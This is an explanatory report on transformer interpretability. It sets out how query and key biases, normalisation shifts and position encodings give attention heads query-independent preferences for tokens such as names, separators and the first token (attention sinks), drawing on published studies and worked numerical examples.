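# Why Transformer Attention Heads Favour Certain Token Types Regardless of the Query

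## How an attention head scores tokens

A transformer is a neural network that processes text as a sequence of small units, usually to predict missing or upcoming ones. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most large language models descend from it. The transformer's central operation is attention, which lets each position in a text draw information from other positions. Components called attention heads carry out this operation. A model has dozens or hundreds of them, sometimes thousands, and each spreads its attention over the text differently.

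Many attention heads give more weight to certain types of token, such as personal names, punctuation marks or the first token in the text, almost regardless of which position the query comes from. This happens because of how a head calculates each token's score.

### Tokens and the residual stream

An attention head scores tokens, which are words, fragments of words, punctuation marks and a few special markers. The English–German system of Vaswani and colleagues had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens. Token boundaries can look arbitrary. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Ralph", which may be a single token after a space but split into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph. A head that "attends to names" therefore attends to the tokens that make up names, sometimes to only one fragment of a name.

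The model first looks up a learned vector for each token, its embedding. Each layer then computes something from the current vectors and adds the result to them, so the vector at any position is the original embedding plus everything earlier layers have added there. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. Each vector has hundreds of coordinates in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Attention layers move information between positions, and the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) that alternate with them process each position separately. An attention head in the middle of the network receives a vector for the token "Sally" that can encode much more than the word itself, such as that it is a first name and that "Aunt" came just before it.

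### From vectors to attention weights

Write x_i for the vector that a head reads at position i. The head multiplies it by three learned matrices and obtains three much shorter vectors, often 64 or 128 numbers long:

q_i = W_Q x_i (the query)
k_i = W_K x_i (the key)
v_i = W_V x_i (the value)

The terms "query", "key" and "value" come from database search. In this analogy, a position's query describes the information to look for, its key describes the information it has available, and its value is the content it passes on. The analogy is useful but somewhat misleading, because it suggests that every high score reflects a match between a request and the information requested.

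To decide how much position i attends to position j, the head computes an attention score

s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The dot product multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results, so it is large when they are long and point in similar directions. The division keeps scores in a workable range. If the coordinates of q and k were independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product would have variance d, and with d = 64 a typical score would lie around 8 above or below zero. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that scores of that size push the next step, the softmax, into a region where the gradients that drive training almost vanish.

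The softmax turns the scores in a row (one query, all the keys) into attention weights:

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im)

The weights are positive and add up to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. In GPT-type models, a mask first sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero, so each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it. BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in blanks in a text, has no such mask and attends in both directions. In both cases, a head must distribute its full weight among the tokens even when none of them are relevant to it. This is a major reason for attention sinks, tokens that absorb a large share of attention almost regardless of their content.

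Now add the same number c to every score in a row. The weights do not change:

exp(s_ij + c) / Σ_m exp(s_im + c) = e^c exp(s_ij) / (e^c Σ_m exp(s_im)) = a_ij

Adding the same number to every score in a row leaves the softmax weights unchanged, so scores of 102, 101 and 100 give the same weights as 2, 1 and 0. The number can differ from one query to the next, so any part of the score that depends only on the query token has no effect on the weights. A part that depends only on the key token varies along the row, so it raises the scores of some tokens relative to others for every query.

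An attention weight depends on the differences between its score and the other scores in the row, not on the size of that score alone. The ratio of two weights equals exp(s_ij − s_im), so a score that is 3 higher than another gets about twenty times the weight.

### Where to look and what to copy

Once it has its weights, the head averages the value vectors accordingly, multiplies the average by a fourth matrix, W_O, and adds the result to the residual stream at position i. Its contribution there is

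Σ_j a_ij W_O W_V x_j

Elhage and colleagues observed that the four matrices only ever act in two pairs. W_Q and W_K affect nothing except the score, and they merge into a single matrix W_QK, the transpose of W_Q times W_K:

s_ij = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j / √d

The product W_Q^T W_K is the QK part of the head, which determines which tokens the head attends to. The product W_O W_V is the OV part, which determines what the head copies from those tokens. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" proposes separating the two by running a model twice, recording all the attention weights on the first run and reusing them on the second. The second run doesn't need the QK parts. In the models the paper studied, which had attention layers but no MLPs, the output of the second run is a linear function of the tokens.

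Because a head's QK and OV parts work separately, the head can raise the probability of wrong phrases. Suppose a head helps to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK part links "in" and "at" back to "keep", and its OV part links "keep" forward to "mind" and "bay". Neither part depends on all three words, so the head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay". Elhage and colleagues found many errors of this kind in their small models.

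A head's tendency to attend to names or the first token is a property of its QK part. This tendency may have little effect on the model's output, because the head can give a token most of its attention weight and still copy almost nothing from it if the OV part maps that token to a short vector.

The QK formula is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in x_i when x_j is fixed and linear in x_j when x_i is fixed. This lets us split a score into parts when x_i and x_j are each sums of components. The score is then the sum of the scores of every pair made of one component from x_i and one from x_j.

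### Constants in the query

The projections of Vaswani and colleagues are plain matrix multiplications. Several widely used implementations, the original BERT code among them, add a learned constant vector to each, as Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2020), in *Multi-Head Attention*, point out:

q_i = W_Q x_i + b_Q
k_j = W_K x_j + b_K

The query bias b_Q is the same at every position of every text. Its dot product with a key owes nothing to the token doing the attending, which makes it the most obvious home for a preference that holds across all queries. (With both biases present the score expands into four parts, and the shift argument above disposes of two.)

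A query can have a constant part even if the architecture leaves out b_Q. Elhage and colleagues omit biases from their equations on the grounds that a model without them can imitate one that has them. If one coordinate of x_i always equals one, the weights that read it act as a bias. More generally, any component that x_i has in common across all tokens adds the same vector to every query.

Normalisation can supply such a common component. Before a head reads the residual stream, most current models rescale the vector at each position. Kan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*, describe this placement as the standard one, though the 2017 design normalised after each layer's output had joined the stream. The x_i in the formulas above is then the normalised vector. Layer normalisation, or LayerNorm, computes

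LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's own coordinates, ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and γ and β are learned. The shift β is identical for every token. After the query projection it becomes W_Q β, so that a head behind a LayerNorm has the constant W_Q β + b_Q in each of its queries, and W_Q β remains even if the projection has no bias. Kan and colleagues state the geometry: the outputs of a LayerNorm all lie on an ellipsoid, and its centre is β, which is in general some way from zero.

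RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed as a cheaper substitute, divides by the root mean square of the coordinates and does not subtract the mean:

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / RMS(x)

In tests, models with RMSNorm performed about as well as those with LayerNorm and ran 7 to 64 per cent faster, and RMSNorm has since become common. It does not subtract the mean, and in the form that Kan and colleagues give for transformers, it also has no learned shift. The missing shift matters more here, because a learned shift puts a constant into the query. Subtracting the mean is a fixed linear step, and Guo, Yue and colleagues (2026) show in *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* that many networks can fold it into earlier layers without changing their predictions. A head that follows an RMSNorm and has no projection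 bias, as in Meta's Llama models, has no parameter dedicated to adding a constant to the query, so any constant part must come from the residual stream.

### Position

The score formula does not use word order. Without a mask or added information about position, shuffling the input tokens only shuffles the outputs in the same way. Li (2026) shows this in *Position Encoding in Transformers*, a survey of the remedies.

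BERT and GPT-2 use learned absolute positions. Each model has a learned vector p_i for each position i up to a maximum length, and adds it to the token's embedding before the first layer. This puts position information in the residual stream, so the first-layer key at position j contains the term W_K p_j (ignoring normalisation). The first position's vector is unique to that position and the same in every text, so a key projection can detect it directly.

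Rotary position embedding, or RoPE, which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, introduced, adds nothing to the residual stream. It takes the finished query and key, splits the coordinates of each into pairs, treats every pair as a point in a plane, and rotates that point by an angle proportional to the token's position. Pair number r (counting from zero) turns by 10000^(−2r/d) radians per token. When the head takes the dot product, the two rotations partly cancel and only their difference survives:

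s_ij = q_iᵀ R_(j−i) k_j / √d

Here R_(j−i) is the rotation for the distance between the two tokens. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) calls RoPE the predominant method, and Li lists Llama, Gemma and Qwen among the models that use it, some of them with a base other than 10,000.

With RoPE, even if q_i were identical at every position, its score with a given key would still depend on the distance between them. The size of this effect varies by coordinate pair. The fastest pair turns by a full radian per token, so its contribution changes sign about every three tokens. The slowest pairs barely turn. For Llama 2, with d = 128 and training texts of 4,096 tokens, Li cites a calculation that 36 of the 128 coordinates never complete a turn within a training text. By the formula above, the slowest pair turns by only about 27 degrees over the full length. A preference encoded in the slowest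 coordinates can therefore hold over long distances. Su and colleagues list decay with distance among RoPE's properties, but Li points out that this is a tendency of the sum over many frequencies, and that the score for a particular query and key can rise again further away.

### Features

To say that a head favours names, researchers need a way to detect "is a name" in a vector of several thousand numbers. Single coordinates of the residual stream are unlikely to represent such a property. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the whole stream, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Researchers therefore look for directions. A feature direction is a vector f such that the amount of x lying along f tracks a recognisable property of the token or its context. The property may be as narrow as "this is the word Mary" or as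 generic as "this is a name".

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding such directions. It is a separate, simpler network that researchers train on a large collection of residual stream vectors, and it learns to rebuild each one from a few entries in a long list of directions:

x = a_1 f_1 + a_2 f_2 + … + constant + error

For any given token, nearly all the activations a_1, a_2 and so on are zero, because training penalises using many directions at once. The error is whatever the list does not capture. People or other models then label each direction from the texts on which it is most active. These labels are interpretations, and some fit better than others.

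Because the score is bilinear, we can replace the query token's vector with such a sum and the key token's vector with another, then multiply out. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) did this for Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. One of their texts mentions an Aunt Mary Sue and later stops after "Aunt Mary", and the model continues with "Sue". In the heads behind this answer, features for "Mary" at the query token combined with features for "token after Mary" at the key token, as the database picture would suggest. But the constant term on the query side also combined with generic name features on the key side, which Kamath and colleagues took as a sign that these heads have a general bias towards name tokens.

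The query-dependent and query-independent contributions both raise a name's score, and the attention weight reflects only their total. The weight alone therefore doesn't show whether a head attends to a name because of something in the query token or because it favours names whatever the query.

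## What counts as a standing preference, and which tokens attract one

A standing preference is the part of a head's scores that favours a token in the same way for every query. You can test for one by holding the keys fixed, changing the query, and checking which differences between the tokens' scores remain.

Suppose a text contains "Mary", "the" and a full stop. One query gives them scores of 5, 2 and 1, and another gives them 9, 6 and 5. The second set of scores is the first with 4 added to each, so the softmax turns both into the same weights, and the head's preference for "Mary" is entirely standing. If the second query instead gives 2, 5 and 1, "Mary" and "the" swap places, but both stay ahead of the full stop. The average scores over the two queries are then 3.5, 3.5 and 1, so the head has a standing preference for both words over the full stop, but it chooses between the two words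 by content matching.

Any table of scores splits in this way:

s_ij = r_i + p_j + m_ij

Here p_j is the standing preference, the average score of token j over the queries. The term r_i is a shift common to all of query i's scores, so it cancels in the softmax, and m_ij is the remainder, which includes content matching. In a head without RoPE, p_j is the score that the mean query gives to token j. The split depends on which queries are averaged, so a claim that a head favours names should come with the set of queries for which it holds.

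The test is easy to run in a GPT-type model because the causal mask keeps every earlier key the same when an experimenter changes the last word of a text. In BERT, changing one word alters the vectors at all the other positions from the second layer onwards, so the experimenter has to keep the text fixed and put a different query vector into the head. Most published studies use a weaker test and average attention weights over many queries. If queries of every kind give one token a large weight, a standing preference is the likely reason, but the average does not measure the size of that preference, because each weight also depends on how the same query scores the other tokens.

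A test for a standing preference has to vary the query's position as well as its content, because some heads attend to a position relative to the query. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) reports that, of the 144 heads in BERT-base, four put more than half their attention, on average, on the previous token, and five did the same for the next token. If we change the word at the query position, such a head's target stays where it is, which looks like a standing preference. But if we move the query one place along, the target moves too. A preference for one fixed place, such as the start of the text, survives both changes and counts as standing.

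### Borderline cases

A head described as finding names only after a title such as "Dr" could work in two ways. In the first, the title is the query token, so the head looks back for names at "Dr" and ignores them at other tokens. This is content matching, even though the key side reads only the generic feature "is a name". Averaging over queries can make it look like a standing preference, so the spread across queries matters as well as the mean. For example, if one query in fifty is a title, and a title raises the scores of names by 5, names score 0.1 higher on average even though the other 49 queries give them no advantage. In the second, the title comes just before the name in the text, so the name's own vector can encode "name after a title", and every query scores it highly. This is a standing preference for a narrow type of token.

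A head may also attend to some default token only when nothing matches. Clark and colleagues found a head of this kind in layer 8 of BERT. Leaving special tokens aside, it gave the most weight to the right verb for 86.8 per cent of direct objects, compared with 40 per cent for the best fixed-distance rule. For words that were not nouns, it mostly attended to a separator token. The weight on the separator depends on the query, but its score may not. Suppose a default token always scores 8 and a hundred others score 0. The default gets 97 per cent of the weight. If one of the hundred now matches the query and scores 12, the default drops to 2 per cent, although its score has not changed. By the test this is a standing preference, which a content match sometimes outweighs. A head could produce the same weights by lowering the default's score whenever the query is a noun, so distinguishing the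 two mechanisms requires looking at the scores.

The last case is a word that a head favours because an earlier head wrote a feature onto it. Suppose an earlier head marks "bank" as the subject of its sentence, and a later head gives subjects a high score whatever the query. The later head has a standing preference for the feature, not the word, so "bank" loses its advantage in a sentence where it is the object. The earlier head may well have used content matching to find the subject. In BERT, it may even have used the word that later acts as the query, which is another reason to hold the key vectors fixed, not just the words.

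### Separators in BERT

BERT's input begins with an opening token, CLS, and each passage ends with a separator, SEP. Clark and colleagues ran the model on 1,000 segments of Wikipedia, each made of two paragraphs and most of them 128 tokens long. If attention were spread evenly, the two separators in a segment would together receive about 1/64 of it. In layers 6 to 10 they received more than half. Heads in the early layers favoured CLS, and those in the deepest layers favoured full stops and commas. Clark and colleagues point out that CLS and SEP appear in every input and are never hidden during training, while full stops and commas are the most common tokens after "the".

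In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) looked for preferences among ordinary words. They plotted each head's weights as a grid with one row per query and one column per key, so a token that every query attends to appears as a vertical stripe. They used versions of BERT trained further on tasks such as paraphrase detection and sentiment analysis, and expected some stripes to fall on nouns, verbs, pronouns, subjects, objects or negation words, depending on the task. Almost all the stripes fell on the opening token and the separators. Some heads attended more to nouns, direct objects or negation words after the extra training, but these weights were negligible compared with those on the special tokens.

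A head can still strongly prefer some words to others when all their weights are negligible. A separator with a very high score leaves little weight for other tokens, but most of that remainder can go to nouns. Kovaleva and colleagues compared weights, so their result is better evidence of how much the separators dominate than of how the head ranks the other tokens.

### Rare words in translation models

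Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, found a head that favours informative tokens. They trained models to translate English into Russian, German and French, and studied the 48 heads that process the English sentence. In every model, one first-layer head gave the most weight to the least frequent tokens. In the model trained on film subtitles, its largest weight went to the rarest token in 66 per cent of cases and to one of the two rarest in 83 per cent, leaving out sentences whose rarest token was among the 500 most common. In the models trained on other translation data, the largest weight went to one of the two rarest in more than half of cases.

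The head can favour the rarest word in a sentence without comparing tokens. If a key's score rises with the rarity of its word, the softmax gives the most weight to the rarest word. Because the head is in the first layer, its only information about rarity comes from the token's embedding and position. Voita and colleagues did not vary the query while holding the keys fixed, so the evidence for a standing preference is indirect, but it is hard to see what kind of matching would make most words in a sentence attend to its rarest one.

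Voita and colleagues also traced the model's predictions back through the network to estimate how much each head contributed to them. The rare-word head contributed much more than the others in its layer. When they removed heads until 17 of the 48 remained, those 17 still included one that attended to rare words.

### The first token as an attention sink

In GPT-type models the favoured token is usually the first. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named the phenomenon in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, after encountering it while trying to reduce memory use in long conversations. A language model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and keeping only the most recent ones saves memory. Xiao and colleagues tried this with Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens and measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts the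 text. Perplexity was 5,158 when the model kept the latest 1,024 tokens in memory. It fell to 5.40 when the model kept the first four tokens of the book and the latest 1,020.

The opening words of a book are unlikely to matter much to a sentence tens of thousands of tokens later. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the first four tokens with line breaks, perplexity rose only to 5.60. They also found that in the smaller Llama-2-7B, on texts of 4,096 tokens, more than half of the last token's attention often went to the first token in all but the bottom two layers. Dropping the first tokens harmed some models less than others. In Falcon-7B, it raised perplexity only from about 12 to 18.

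The line-break experiment suggests that position decides which token becomes the sink, but *House of Cards* (2024) reports that the start-of-text token of Llama-3-8B becomes a sink even in the middle or at the end of a text. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) links this difference to training. If every training text begins with the start token, the model comes to rely on that token, and removing it afterwards removes the sink and harms performance. If the start token has no fixed place in training, whichever token comes first becomes the sink.

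Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, came closer to testing what happens when the query changes. They gave the models 64-token sequences and counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 0.3 of its attention on average. In Llama-3-8B, 99 per cent of heads passed this threshold on ordinary text, and 91 per cent still did on tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. Random tokens remove almost everything that content matching could use, so most of this preference must be a standing one.

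When Gu and colleagues repeated a single token 64 times, the figure for Llama-3-8B fell to zero, while for GPT2-XL it fell only from 77 to 62 per cent. They proved that in a model with RoPE, such as Llama, the repeated tokens have identical vectors at every position, so nothing distinguishes the first. In GPT-2, the learned position vectors keep the first token distinct. Later sections explain how each model turns such a difference into a high score.

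Standing preferences include more than sinks. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines a sink as a low-information token that receives far more attention than its content warrants. Its examples include BERT's special tokens, the first tokens, delimiters and weakly meaningful words in GPT-type models, and background patches in image models. The rare-word head and heads that favour names fall outside that definition.

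### Sinks in recent models

On web text, *From Attention to Activation* (2024) found that the first token received 52 per cent of all attention and was the most attended token for 76 per cent of query–head pairs. The paper reports similar behaviour across the Llama, DeepSeek and GPT-2 series. Newer models vary much more. *ValueDiff* (Park, Choi and Lee, 2026) measured eleven open models, some with design features that tend to go with weaker sinks. These features include softcapping, which limits how large a score can get; query–key normalisation, which rescales every query and key; gating, which lets a head scale down its own output; and a learned sink, which is an extra number in each head's softmax that takes up weight without belonging to any token.

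| Model | Design feature | Mean weight on the first token | Heads that give it more than 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | none of these | 0.59 | 80% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | none of these | 0.61 | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | none of these | 0.32 | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | none of these | 0.28 | 39% |
| Gemma2-2B | softcapping | 0.33 | 46% |
| Gemma2-9B | softcapping | 0.40 | 54% |
| Qwen3-4B | query–key normalisation | 0.41 | 55% |
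| Gemma3-4B | query–key normalisation | 0.20 | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | gating | 0.03 | 2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | gating | 0.03 | 1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | learned sink | 0.03 | 3% |

The models with gating or a learned sink have almost no first-token sink. Softcapping and query–key normalisation show no clear pattern, since Qwen2.5 has neither but has a smaller sink than Qwen3-4B. The models also differ in training data and much else, so the table cannot isolate the effect of any one feature. Park and colleagues counted heads using texts of 2,048 tokens. Gu and colleagues found that the count tends to fall as texts get longer, which may be why 80 per cent of heads pass here and 99 per cent passed in their test of a closely related Llama model.

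Chance in training also affects how much attention the first position receives, at least in very small models. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes three training runs with the same architecture, data and schedule but different random seeds. The first position ended up with 46, 9 and 41 per cent of the attention.

Park and colleagues also measured how much a head's ranking of tokens stays the same when the query changes. For pairs of query positions in the same text, they took the 256 tokens that received the most attention from each, considering only tokens visible to both, and divided the number of shared tokens by the number in either set. The average was 0.35 for Llama 3.1-8B and between 0.32 and 0.48 across nine models. That is not far above chance. Random rankings would average about 0.25 under this procedure, because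 early in a text there are barely more than 256 tokens to choose from. The comparison also changes the query's position along with its content, and many of the 256 tokens have tiny weights. Even so, it suggests that in a model like Llama the standing preference is concentrated on very few tokens. The first token receives well over half the weight on average, while much of the order below it changes from query to query.

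### Large weights and small contributions

A head can attend strongly to a token and still copy little from it. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured how far this happens in BERT. For each token they computed

‖a_ij f(x_j)‖, where f(x_j) = W_O (W_V x_j + b_V)

which is the length of the vector that the head actually adds on account of token j. They used the Wikipedia data of Clark and colleagues. By weight, separators and punctuation dominated, as before. By the length of the added vector, they contributed little. The two factors tend to cancel: for separators, the rank correlation between the weight and the length of f(x_j) was −0.69, against −0.06 for ordinary words.

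Common words also had short vectors. A word's frequency rank (a higher number means a rarer word) correlated at 0.75 with the length of f(x_j) and at only 0.06 with its attention weight. BERT thus reduces the influence of common words mostly through shorter vectors and hardly at all through lower attention weights. These figures are averages over all heads, so a single head could still behave like the one in the translation models.

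Clark and colleagues had already suspected that attending to a separator is a way of doing nothing. They calculated how much a small change in each attention weight would change BERT's prediction error, and from layer 5 onwards, changing the attention to separators had very little effect. They also considered whether separators might collect a summary of the passage for other heads to read. If so, separators should attend broadly over the text, but in the heads that process them, more than 90 per cent of their attention went to separators.

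*Telling BERT's full story* (2020) disagrees. It traces the contents of BERT's vectors back to the input words and concludes that separators do store general context, which heads in the middle layers then pick up. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work that makes a similar case for sinks in models that process images and text. The findings on BERT may be compatible, since a separator can hold a summary of the passage while each head copies only a little of it. In a GPT-type model, the first token cannot summarise the text because it can attend only to itself, so its vector is the same whatever follows.

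Even a token that contributes nothing can affect the output by taking weight from other tokens. If a head gives 60 per cent of its weight to the first token, deleting that token multiplies the remaining weights by 2.5, along with whatever the head copies from the other tokens. This fits the results of Xiao and colleagues, who found that replacing the first tokens with line breaks did little harm but deleting them ruined the predictions. The calculation by Clark and colleagues would miss this effect because it changes one weight while holding the others fixed.

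Separators receive half of BERT's attention in some layers, but that does not mean half of what those layers copy comes from separators. It also does not explain why separators score far above the words around them for so many different queries. The cause must act through the queries and keys.

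## The four parts of a score in a head with bias terms

When a head has a query bias and a key bias, each of its scores is the sum of four parts, one of which favours the same tokens whatever the query. To find them, multiply out the dot product, leaving aside the division by √d, which scales all four alike:

(W_Q x_i + b_Q) · (W_K x_j + b_K) = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) + b_Q · (W_K x_j) + (W_Q x_i) · b_K + b_Q · b_K

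| Part | Depends on | Effect on the attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) | query token and key token | content matching |
| b_Q · (W_K x_j) | key token only | standing preference |
| (W_Q x_i) · b_K | query token only | none |
| b_Q · b_K | neither | none |

Both parts that contain b_K have the same value for every key in a row. Raising a whole row equally leaves the softmax weights unchanged, so these two parts drop out and the weights depend only on

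(W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) + b_Q · (W_K x_j)

Removing the key bias from a head therefore leaves its attention weights unchanged. The query bias does affect the weights, because its part of the score varies from key to key. That part is the same for every query, so it is a standing preference for certain keys.

The query-bias term may not account for all of a head's standing preference. If the vectors W_Q x_i share a component, the first part of the score also contains a preference, so a head without a query bias can still have a standing preference.

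### The direction that the query bias picks out

We can move the key matrix to the other side of the dot product:

b_Q · (W_K x_j) = (W_Kᵀ b_Q) · x_j

The vector g = W_Kᵀ b_Q has as many coordinates as the residual stream (768 in BERT-base, where each head's queries and keys have 64). It depends only on the head's parameters, so it is the same for every text. The head's preference for a token is the dot product of g and the token's vector.

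This is how a head can favour a whole type of token. Suppose f is the feature direction for "is a name" and g · f = 0.5. If that feature has an activation of 4 on a token, it adds 2 to the token's score, whichever name it is and whatever the query. A feature at right angles to g adds nothing in this way.

*Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View* gives another way to picture the same quantity. It replaces the query bias with a fixed vector c, chosen so that W_Q c = b_Q, and adds c to every token's vector on the query side before the projection, which leaves the scores unchanged. The preference for token j is then cᵀ W_QK x_j, the score that token j would get from an imaginary query token with vector c. The method needs a W_Q that a computer can invert without large errors, which was true of the heads of GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B.

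### A worked example

Take a head with two-dimensional vectors and let W_Q and W_K both be the identity matrix, so that they change nothing. The text contains three tokens with these keys:

Mary (2, 0), ran (0, 2), the (0, 0)

The query bias is b_Q = (1, 0). When the content part of the query is zero, the query equals the bias, and the scores are 2, 0 and 0. The softmax gives "Mary" a weight of 0.79 and the other two tokens 0.11 each. Without the bias, all three scores would be zero and each token would get a weight of one third.

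Other queries change the weights, but the contribution of the bias stays the same:

| Query content | Scores with the bias (Mary, ran, the) | Weights with the bias | Weights without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2, 0, 0 | 0.79, 0.11, 0.11 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| (0, 1) | 2, 2, 0 | 0.47, 0.47, 0.06 | 0.11, 0.79, 0.11 |
| (0, 2) | 2, 4, 0 | 0.12, 0.87, 0.02 | 0.02, 0.96, 0.02 |
| (−1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.06, 0.47, 0.47 |

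The bias always adds 2 to the score of "Mary", which multiplies its weight relative to that of "the" by e², or about 7.4. The query (0, 2) matches "ran" strongly enough to outweigh this addition. The query (−1, 0) cancels it exactly, so the weights are equal although the head still has its bias. Equal weights for one query are therefore not evidence that a head lacks a standing preference.

Adding a key bias b_K = (3, 0) changes the keys to (5, 0), (3, 2) and (3, 0). The query with zero content now gives scores of 5, 3 and 3, which are the old scores plus 3, so the weights are still 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. For the query content (0, 2), the scores change from 2, 4 and 0 to 5, 7 and 3, and the weights again stay the same.

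### Names and sizes of the two surviving parts

Cordonnier and colleagues, who published this expansion, call (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) the "context" part and b_Q · (W_K x_j) the "content" part. Their "context" part is what this report calls content matching. They separate the two because their method compresses a layer's query and key matrices by letting the heads share them, which can only approximate the matching part. The preference, their "content" part, can be kept exactly by storing the vector W_Kᵀ b_Q for each head.

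Later papers use other names. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) calls the two parts "comparison" and "self-assertion". *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) describes the preference as a "source-agnostic shift", where the source is the token that attends.

Kamoda and colleagues computed both parts for the first layer of GPT-2 from its parameters, without running the model on any text. Because a first-layer vector combines a token embedding with a position vector, the matching part splits into four terms and the preference into two, one for the token's identity and one for its position. One of the four matching terms compares two token embeddings. On this term, one head scores "Liber" above every other token in the vocabulary when the query is the fragment "tarian", and another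 head's top three tokens for "Jackson" are "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". A fixed preference could not produce these pairings of word fragments and of first names with surnames, because it is the same for every query.

The algebra does not determine how large each part is. Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026), in *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, trained small models to match captions such as "A is on the left of B" to rows of ten pixels containing two objects. In a one-layer model, the matching part made up most of each score. One version identified the right caption for 82 per cent of new object pairs. Removing b_Q's contribution to the scores of positions lowered this only to 81 per cent. Removing the interaction between the query's token embedding and the key's position lowered it to 55 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing left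 or right. But in GPT-2, the query bias accounts for much of the attention to the first token, as the next section describes.

### Overwriting the biases of trained models

Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, also proved that the key bias is redundant, then tested the result on trained models. They ran two sizes each of RoBERTa (a retrained version of BERT) and BART (which reads a text with one transformer and writes with another) on the first 100 sentences of Wikipedia's article on machine learning. Then they set the coordinates of one kind of bias in every attention layer to 0, 1, 10 or random numbers between −5 and 5, and ran the sentences again.

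For each model, they recorded the largest change in any coordinate of the final layer's vectors, rounded up to a power of ten. Overwriting the key biases changed no coordinate by more than 0.0001 in the smaller RoBERTa or 0.00001 in the other three models, even when the new values were random. Overwriting the query biases produced changes of up to 1, 10 or 100, depending on the model and the new values.

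In exact arithmetic, the key biases would have had no effect. Namazifar and colleagues attribute the tiny remaining effect to rounding. The softmax of 0.1 and 0.2 should be identical to that of 5.1 and 5.2, but a computer's results agree only to about nine decimal places, and such errors build up over many layers.

They also measured the accuracy of versions of the larger RoBERTa trained for three tasks, after replacing the biases with random numbers between −5 and 5:

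| Task | Original | Random key biases | Random query biases | Random value biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a review positive or negative? | 96.4% | 96.4% | 70.1% | 49.1% |
| Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it or neither? | 90.6% | 90.6% | 41.0% | 31.8% |
| Do two questions mean the same? | 92.1% | 92.1% | 64.3% | 36.8% |

The results for the key bias are very clear, but those for the query bias are harder to interpret. A random query bias replaces a head's learned preference with an arbitrary one that may be much stronger, and Namazifar and colleagues made this change in every head at once. The fall in accuracy therefore shows that the model is sensitive to b_Q, but not how much it relied on the learned preferences. Setting b_Q to zero comes closer to testing that reliance, but the paper gives no accuracy figures for this version. The largest change in any coordinate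 of the final vectors was between 1 and 10 in three of the four models and between 0.1 and 1 in the larger RoBERTa, but these maximums don't show how large a typical change was.

Training without key biases makes no difference either. Namazifar and colleagues trained GPT-2 and RoBERTa from scratch with and without them, three times each. The average prediction error was 2.9251 with key biases and 2.9250 without them for GPT-2, and 5.8890 and 5.8909 for RoBERTa. Neither difference was statistically significant. People who adapt a trained model to a new task by adjusting only its biases gain slightly from leaving the key biases alone. In the larger BART, this reduced the number of parameters to adjust by 11 per cent, and the model's summaries scored as well as before.

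### Folding in the shift of a normalisation layer

The learned shift β of a LayerNorm adds the constant W_Q β to every query, and we can fold this constant into an effective query bias:

b_Q′ = W_Q β + b_Q

On the key side, the same step gives an effective key bias of W_K β + b_K, which drops out of the softmax as b_K did. The standing preference due to constants in the query is then b_Q′ · W_K (γ ⊙ z_j), where z_j is token j's vector after LayerNorm subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, but before it applies γ and β.

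Folding doesn't change the score, but it changes how we divide it into parts. The product of W_Q β with a key is the same for every query, yet before folding it counts towards (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j), the part we labelled content matching. After folding, it counts towards the preference. Measuring the two parts without folding will underestimate how much of the score comes from constants, or overestimate it if W_Q β and b_Q partly cancel.

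Kamoda and colleagues also fold the scale γ and the subtraction of the mean into the matrices, which leaves only the division by the standard deviation. That step cannot go into a fixed matrix because the divisor differs from token to token. Because of this division, the head's preference for a token depends on the direction of the token's vector and hardly at all on the vector's length.

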